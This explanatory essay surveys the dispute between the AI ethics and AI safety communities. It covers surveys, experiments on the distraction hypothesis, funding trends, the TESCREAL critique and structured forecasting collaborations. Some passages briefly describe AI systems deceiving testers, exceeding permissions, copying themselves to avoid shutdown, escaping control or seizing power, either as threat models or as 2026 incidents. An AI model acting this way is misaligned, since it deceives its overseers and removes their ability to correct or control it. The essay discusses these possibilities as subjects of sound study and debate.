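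The choice of statements could decide the outcome. Bristow and colleagues think that the communities agree that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, but disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. A survey about companies would favour a small actual gap, and one about control would favour a large one. A fair study would include several kinds of item:

- **Seriousness:** how serious a problem is discrimination by AI systems, and how serious is the possibility of losing control of them?
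- **Forecasts:** how likely is it that people will lose control of an advanced AI system by 2050?
- **Priorities:** how would you divide $100 million of research money between present harms and catastrophic risks?
- **Policies:** should a company need a licence to train a model above a stated size, and should it have to test a hiring system for bias before selling it?

Each respondent would give their own answer and then predict the average answer of participants from each community. A random half could make the predictions first, to check whether stating one's own view affects the predictions. The researchers could also pay some respondents for accurate predictions and ask some to predict the spread of answers. Everyone should answer within the same few weeks, because opinions about AI can change quickly after a major release.

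For each item, the study would compare the perceived gap with the actual one. These are four possible results, in points out of 100:

| Actual gap | Perceived gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | The communities are close but believe they are far apart |
| 40 | 70 | They are far apart and exaggerate the distance |
| 40 | 40 | They are far apart and know it |
| 40 | 20 | They are further apart than they realise |

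The first two results would be false polarization, and the last two would count against it. Only the first would support the idea that the communities mostly agree. The researchers should decide beforehand how large an exaggeration would matter, such as 10 points. The claim would fail if the perceived gap exceeded the actual one by clearly less than that on most items. It would also be doubtful if the exaggeration disappeared when respondents had a reason to be accurate, or if it appeared on minor policies but not on priorities, which the communities quarrel about most. The researchers should report each community's results separately, because one may misjudge the other much more than it is misjudged.

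The same study could ask respondents whether they have worked with people from the other community, how many of its papers they have read in the past year, and where they usually see its views. If people with co-authors in both fields guessed the other side's views no better than people who knew that side only from social media, lack of contact would be a poor explanation for any errors.

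## Does warning of catastrophe draw concern or money away from present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, AI ethics and AI safety can each gain only the attention and money that the other loses, so they would be rivals even if they understood each other perfectly. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in June 2023. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones diverts both money and legislators' attention.

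The strongest form of the hypothesis could be true even if no one stopped caring about discrimination. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and officials and funders take cues from one another about what is urgent. If famous scientists and the heads of AI companies talk about extinction, hearings, institutes and grants will focus on it, and people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job or loan will have to wait. AI companies may not mind, since rules against a future danger cost them less today than rules against products they already sell. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the existential narrative an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism (making money from people's personal data) and the concentration of power.

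Attention is limited, but concern about extinction doesn't necessarily draw it away from present harms. Time spent on extinction could come from subjects unrelated to AI, or a warning about one danger of AI could make people look harder at the others. AI companies, as well as their critics, can use the argument that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges".

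The hypothesis comes in three versions, which need different evidence:

- **Public worry:** people who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms.
- **The policy agenda:** ministers and legislators who take up catastrophic risk do less about present harms.
- **Money and talent:** funders and researchers who turn to catastrophic risk would otherwise have supported work on present harms.

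### What headlines do to public worry

Psychologists have two opposing theories about how one fear affects another. One is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new threat pushes older ones out. The other is that worry spreads, so people who become anxious about one danger grow more anxious about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the evidence as mixed. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change. A few headlines about AI may not displace an established worry either.

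Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of headlines in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people, with 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All the participants were American except half of those in the second experiment, who were British. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

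Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. They had these effects on ratings of present harms:

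| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they were testing many hypotheses. They had preregistered 69, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data.

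Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only the first is clearly more than chance. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Critics could reasonably take it seriously, since someone who has just read about extinction might find a biased hiring system less important. But Study 3 repeated the question and found a slight rise, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. That makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely but does not rule out one of up to 0.2.

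The impact question may also have been a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as that of present harms, although human extinction would be worse than a biased algorithm. They don't seem to have used the scale to compare how bad the two are, so it's hard to know what a fall of 0.42 would have meant.

The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through a year of news about extinction, so they can't show how that year of news affected people. Google search data cover the longer period, and most of the data are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. After the spring of 2023, searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and the AI Now Institute were more common than in the months just after ChatGPT's release, while searches for Emily Bender and the Alan Turing Institute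 fell slightly. But interest in AI as a whole was growing, and searches about present harms might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That claim is more cautious than the title of her paper and closer to what the experiments support.

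### Do the two concerns rise together?

A much smaller experiment suggests that the two worries may reinforce each other. *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* reports on 82 students who answered questions about AI safety and AI bias, some starting with one subject and some with the other. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Students who were more concerned about safety tended to be more concerned about bias (a correlation of 0.28). Those who answered the safety questions first expressed more support for policies against bias.

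With 82 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. It could also exist because some people worry about everything, or tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. The effect of question order is even weaker evidence. The survey measured three attitudes to each of the two subjects: how important the problem was, support for policy, and support for research funding. Only one of the six resulting tests was significant, and if no effects existed, six tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The author did the project for a course on AI safety, and its title claims more than one result from 82 students can support. It's fairer to say that the experiment found no sign of distraction but was too small to rule it out.

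Both experiments let people rate every danger as serious, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18 with three on each of six themes. For each set, they asked which message would make the person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely to.

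Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality, the theme closest to the ethics community's work, also did poorly. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk that is easier to picture than existential risk, did moderately well. People seem to have responded to dangers they could imagine happening to their own families or country, regardless of which community usually raises them.

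This test can't show that one message displaces another, because it didn't measure people's concern about jobs before and after they read about extinction. At most, it suggests that warnings of extinction compete poorly for the public's attention. Participants were also only predicting their own behaviour, and saying you would sign a petition is easier than signing one. With only three messages per theme, one poorly worded message can noticeably lower the average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

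Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They share the safety community's fear of catastrophe and were looking for messages that would lead to regulation. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will bring in safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but they admit that such campaigns could lead only to limited measures such as parental controls for chatbots. If they are right, talking more about present harms would serve safety advocates' own goals.

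### Why worry doesn't settle the matter

People can worry about AI catastrophe and present harms at the same time, but the director of a research institute with money for ten projects has to divide it between them. If she funded five projects on biased algorithms last year and funds only two this year, research on that problem has lost funding, even if she and the institute's funders are as worried about it as ever.

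Most participants in the experiments will also never decide what such an institute studies. A few dozen ministers, officials and donors make these choices, and they hear about AI more from advisers and company executives than from headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, accepting that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

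*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that shared visions of the future shape what institutions fund and regulate. *What Is AI Safety?* describes how this could happen even if nobody decides that present harms are unimportant. Suppose a government sets up an AI safety body and defines safety as preventing catastrophe from future systems. Its staff will rank research proposals by how much they reduce that danger, so a study of biased hiring will rank last however good it is. When ministers want advice on AI safety, they will call experts on catastrophe. Companies could also advertise their commitment to safety while resisting rules on the products they sell.

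### What governments put on the agenda

Britain is the critics' best example. At the AI safety summit its government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics, including a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replied that nothing had been lost. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he wrote that others were already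 dealing with bias. In a written statement to Parliament, he said that the institute's work had never centred on bias.

Kyle's reply would be more convincing if he could show that the work elsewhere in government had grown, or at least had not shrunk, because an expert institute with its own staff can do things that a busy department can't. But the government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse in place of bias, rather than extinction, and some of these are present harms. The case shows that a minister can narrow an institute's remit in a way that leaves out the ethics community's concerns, but it is weaker evidence that warnings about losing control of AI made him do it.

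American policy in 2023 fits the hypothesis less well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued seven months after the pause letter, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini, despite her warning that same month, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and we can't tell from these bills how many there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

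Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, used to argue that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. He has since said publicly that he was wrong, including about the effect on policy. In his view, the two communities' campaigns have often helped each other since the executive order, even though the communities have generally been unwilling to work together.

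Some policies do force a choice between the two communities' concerns. A commenter on the student experiment pointed out that some safety advocates wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to make a race between developers less likely. That would concentrate power, which many in the ethics community regard as a harm in itself. The two sides would still disagree about this policy even if legislators had unlimited time for both subjects.

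### Who gets the money

Funding for AI safety has grown fast. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The estimates for each funder in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the estimates are rough, and the totals count some money twice because one funder passed it to another.

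Money for work on present harms has grown too, from a much lower level. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, a joint project on AI ethics at MIT and Harvard received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) was pooling money from 14 foundations to support 30 organisations. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a pledge by ten foundations to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security.

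Individual organisations did not obviously lose funding after the open letters of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year at the same time. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have nearly decided on these two before the letters. That explanation is less likely to apply to the $500 million pledge, which came later.

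Funding for work on present harms grew after 2023 but probably fell relative to safety funding. The $500 million comes to $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what safety funders expect to give in 2026. This doesn't compare the two fields' total budgets, because universities, governments and other foundations also fund research on present harms. Individual grants also differ greatly in size. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

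AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, argues that a story about superintelligence drives this funding. Once people see superintelligence as humanity's destiny, controlling it seems more urgent than democratic governance, the environment or corporate accountability. On this view, the problem remains even though Ford still pays for research on bias, because donors who are only now becoming interested in AI learn from the people around them that AI risk means extinction, and may never consider anything else.

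The funding gap between the two fields could also grow without safety drawing money away from ethics. Coefficient Giving says it expanded its AI safety funding mainly because it believes AI could transform the world within a few years, and it doesn't describe moving money out of AI ethics. Its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were never major funders of the ethics community. Money isn't the main constraint on safety work, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have too few advisers to find suitable projects. Donors with more money than they can place could support both fields, so their neglect of present harms would come from their priorities rather than a shortage of funds.

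Evidence of a trade-off would be a funder or ministry that took up catastrophic risk and then cut its work on present harms, while similar bodies that ignored catastrophic risk kept theirs. Researchers could look for this in foundations' grant databases and the budgets of government institutes. They would have to count money for new projects as well as cuts to old ones, or they would miss the newly interested donors AlgorithmWatch has in mind.

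Researchers may be scarcer than money. Both fields recruit graduates who understand machine learning, and Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. An organisation that depends on $500,000 grants can't match those offers, so the ethics community could lose researchers even while its funding rises.

However, warnings of catastrophe are only one influence on what researchers work on. *Brainrot* (2026) cites legal obligations, commercial incentives and how easy a threat is to identify as reasons some AI risks get more work than others. Companies work on discrimination and hate speech partly because the law requires it, regardless of what their chief executives say about extinction. Researchers could estimate how many people the ethics community is losing to AI safety by asking new recruits to AI safety what they would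 otherwise be doing. If most say they would be building products at a software company, the safety community's growth has drawn very few people away from ethics.

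## Which of the disagreements are real?

Some people in the AI ethics and AI safety communities believe they understand what the other side wants, and they oppose it. If they are right about what it wants, the quarrel would continue even if both communities had all the money they needed.

### Bender's objection to "schism"

By the summer of 2023, people were calling the quarrel between the ethics and safety communities a schism. Bender (2023), in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, objected that the word implies the two were once united, which in her view they never were.

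The fields began separately, which mostly supports her view, though newcomers can still mistake them for a single field. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the names were more or less synonyms until 2022, when he joined OpenAI to work on safety and learned that the communities "despise each other".

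Bender's point is about the past, but groups that were never united can still misjudge each other. American voters, for example, exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans without believing the parties were once the same.

Bender also disagrees with safety researchers about something more basic than history. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist, when it doesn't. Someone who thinks this can't easily say how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. If she writes "0%", a survey will record a forecast, although she objects to the question itself. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) raises a related objection about who gets to choose the field's goals and what makes a goal legitimate, questions that better predictions about AGI would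 not answer.

### The TESCREAL critique

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an attack on the ideas behind AGI. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. People in the first four look forward, in various ways, to technologically enhanced humans, superhuman machines and the settlement of space. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

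Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to these movements, and the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's institute, DAIR, racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In its account, these attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people building them talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

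Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. In their abstract, they argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Engineers can test a hiring tool because they know what it is supposed to do. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru and Torres count among the TESCREAL thinkers, could accept this argument, since he wants AI research to stop.

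The historical argument is weaker as a criticism of safety researchers today. A person can accept an idea without sharing the prejudices of those who first held it, so Gebru and Torres need separate evidence of what safety researchers believe now. Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven views as accepting them all. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans or colonise space. A survey could settle this by asking safety researchers about each view separately.

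Brennan also concedes that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, share some assumptions, though they disagree about almost everything else. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. To someone who rejects all three assumptions, the two men may reasonably look like members of the same camp arguing with each other.

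Torres's main moral objection is to longtermism, because a longtermist might sacrifice people alive today to protect trillions of future lives. Brennan replies that the real dispute is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within decades will worry about it whatever they think of future generations. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to worry without counting anyone not yet born. Häggström, who used to defend AI safety on longtermist grounds, now thinks that making that argument in public is needlessly roundabout and might make the danger seem less urgent.

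At least one part of the TESCREAL critique makes an opponent look more extreme than he is. Hinton told an interviewer that he considered machines replacing humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these "need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison and cut the rest. Their readers would reasonably conclude that Hinton doesn't care much about discrimination. Chambers and colleagues found the same kind of error among students arguing about abortion.

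### Does safety work serve AI companies?

Critics who say that safety work serves AI companies may be talking about motives or about effects. *Nature*'s editors compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, which suggests a deliberate trick. Häggström calls such accusations conspiracy theories. Such a trick would make little sense for many of the people who signed the pause letter, because they were asking the companies to stop their most valuable work.

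The charge about effects is harder to dismiss, because researchers can help a company without meaning to. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots much easier to sell. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the story of existential risk helps recruit talented people for companies that cause present harms, and that political advisers on AI have conflicts of interest.

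Häggström concedes some of this, noting that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and then kept racing to build more capable systems. He adds that safety researchers long avoided calling for a slowdown because they feared being seen as Luddites. That reluctance began to fade only around the end of 2022.

A safety researcher inside an AI company might accept all these facts and still think she should stay, because she expects the company to build the system anyway and wants someone there who understands the danger. An ethics researcher might reply that her presence makes the company look responsible and weakens the case for outside control. They would disagree about who should have power over the technology, even though neither would doubt her sincerity.

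### Do critics dismiss catastrophe without an argument?

Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet, but found that these calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about ethics researchers' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction.

He thinks that anyone who wants them to stop owes them a reply to an argument with three premises:

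- People can build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
- They can do so in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless they take great care over its goals, the machine may pursue aims of its own at humanity's expense.

A critic can reject any of the three premises, but Häggström says that ethics researchers rarely explain which one they think is wrong. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She gives no reason there, though a short magazine quotation leaves little room for one. Bender's view that "AI" names nothing coherent would be an objection to the first premise. Critics make a similar complaint about safety researchers, who they say never explain step by step how extinction would happen.

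They also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Price thinks it falls on those who want to set the danger aside. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Critics can object that such a low threshold would let anyone demand attention by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But the critics distrust these figures, so his reply won't persuade anyone who thinks the experts made them up.

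Häggström finds no good counterarguments, so he looks for psychological causes of the disagreement. He suggests that some ethics researchers have mocked science fiction so often that they now believe their own jokes, and that people used to seeing society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He labels this speculation, but it closely follows the pattern of naive realism because it attributes disagreement to bias.

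### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where arguments about AI diverge. They studied the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that has featured many leading AI researchers and executives. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises supporting each. They then used the models to pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and to assess whether one person could consistently hold both.

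| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs in real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% |

On relationships, most optimists and pessimists were not contradicting each other. Someone who says chatbots comfort the lonely can agree with someone who says human company is better. Existential risk leaves less room for such agreement, because speakers are mostly answering the same question, whether people can keep advanced AI under control. The 82% figure is therefore good evidence that people who argue about extinction are not merely talking past each other. It doesn't mean that 82% of experts disagree, since Koçak and colleagues compared only conclusions that already pointed in opposite directions.

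For each conflicting pair, the models also looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues compared the types of root disagreement with the types of premise in the arguments:

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
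| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

Speakers cited many facts but seldom disagreed about them. Two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, are typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what today's systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to appear as they did for earlier technologies, and he thinks many good AI systems will restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying system will eventually escape any control, and that people will have no second chance after a failure.

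In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts and only 6.7% were about values. Values still divided some speakers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree partly about causes, such as whether the gains will spread, and partly about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help for the people it hurts. In the debate about relationships, a third of all disagreements were about values, but that share could be high by chance because there were only 65 opposing conclusions.

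These results are about optimists and pessimists on one podcast, not the AI ethics and AI safety communities. LeCun is optimistic about AI, but many ethics researchers are as pessimistic about its effects as Yampolskiy, though they expect different ones. An ethics researcher who fears mass unemployment and dismisses the risk of extinction would be a pessimist on one topic and an optimist on the other. Koçak and colleagues also examined one danger at a time, so they couldn't detect disagreement about which danger should come first, which is where the two communities' values are most likely to clash.

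Values are also easy to miss in a transcript. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, and the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method did find value disagreements in the debate about relationships. They also point to a project in which opponents argued for weeks and had every chance to state their values.

### Eight weeks of argument

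That project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

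Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, give these median forecasts:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
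| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well by the end, so ignorance of them can't explain why the groups remained so far apart. The concerned group's forecasts fell slightly, but debate had little to do with it. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

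The participants also searched for cruxes, questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might raise it to 3.4% if an event happens and lower it to 0.4% if it doesn't. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030.

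The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out others when they arrived, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted. Neither starting point is a misunderstanding of the other side, and no single experiment could refute either.

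The two groups were much closer on severe harm over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Some sceptics also found their own low numbers alarming. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. The sceptics' final figure of 0.12%, or about 1 in 830, is 12,000 times Price's limit of one in 10 million, although a risk over most of a century isn't strictly comparable with the risk of one flight. People can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 100 about a danger and still agree that governments should act on it.

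The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how large the gap is among experts generally. The sceptics also didn't represent the ethics community, since most were generalist forecasters. But the project's main result matches that of an earlier, larger tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in that tournament, with rewards for sharing good arguments, barely changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters.

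The participants' forecasting records don't show whom to believe either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups in that tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

### What two rival camps could agree on

A second attempt at structured disagreement brought together two teams that had published competing accounts of AI's future in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI systems that automate AI research and quickly surpass humans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, some members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about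 the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of critical functions such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a company making rapid gains in AI capability in secret would be dangerous.

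Some of the agreement was conditional. Both teams said AI would transform the world if "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people do at least as well, arrived within a decade. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland thought it more likely than not that strong AGI would arrive by then, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years, because they thought AI could match people only through slow contact with the real world.

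The teams also disagreed about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to contain a system even if its goals are wrong. The *AI 2027* team thinks such safeguards will fail against a system much more capable than its overseers. In posts from earlier in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground is hard to find, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic".

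The statement shows that people with very different forecasts can support many of the same precautions. It is weaker evidence of common ground between the ethics and safety communities, because none of the 11 points concerns discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers. One point is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which many ethics researchers would dispute.

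### How the events of 2026 bear on the forecasts

One of the teams' shared predictions was that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks too cautious, because AI proved several famous conjectures in mathematics in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on its own panel of forecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

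These gains count against critics who deny that current methods can produce very capable systems, but they do less to settle the dispute about extinction. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They doubted that such systems would develop deadly goals, that killing everyone would be easy even for a very capable machine, and that society would fail to respond. Faster progress would leave society less time to respond, but it is not direct evidence about a machine's goals.

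Safety incidents are better evidence about goals and control. When a model deceives its testers or exceeds its permissions, as some did in 2026, it becomes harder to argue that AI will do only what its makers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics were more open to demonstrations like these than to theory. But optimists and pessimists can draw opposite lessons from an incident that people discover and fix. LeCun could cite it as an example of the gradual correction he expects, while Yampolskiy could answer that a more capable system would not have been caught.

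The ethics community's argument about power becomes stronger if a few companies own machines that can do more of the world's work. Neither more capable systems nor safety incidents would refute it.

### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, proposes a way to connect the two communities' concerns. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe develops through smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken a society, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

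Suppose people distrust official warnings after seeing fake videos, automation has put many out of work, and governments have used AI surveillance to silence critics. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity in several countries. Each earlier harm makes recovery harder, because people ignore emergency instructions, have no savings and can't tell leaders what is going wrong. Ethics researchers already study most of these harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing them also reduces existential risk, and a forecaster who considers only rogue machines will underestimate that risk.

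Safety researchers can object that societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions, so permanent damage would take an extraordinary combination of harms. The adversarial collaboration defined such damage, short of extinction, as at least a million years with a world population under one million or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Accumulated harm will seldom meet that definition, but it fits more easily into the broader category of severe harm, on which sceptics and concerned participants nearly agreed.

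Ethics researchers may have a different objection. If discrimination matters because it could contribute to the collapse of civilisation, a person wrongly arrested on an algorithm's advice matters only as a small part of a larger danger. Kasirzadeh's idea doesn't require anyone to think this, but a funder who cares only about existential risk might, and would then ignore any injustice that seemed unlikely to spread.

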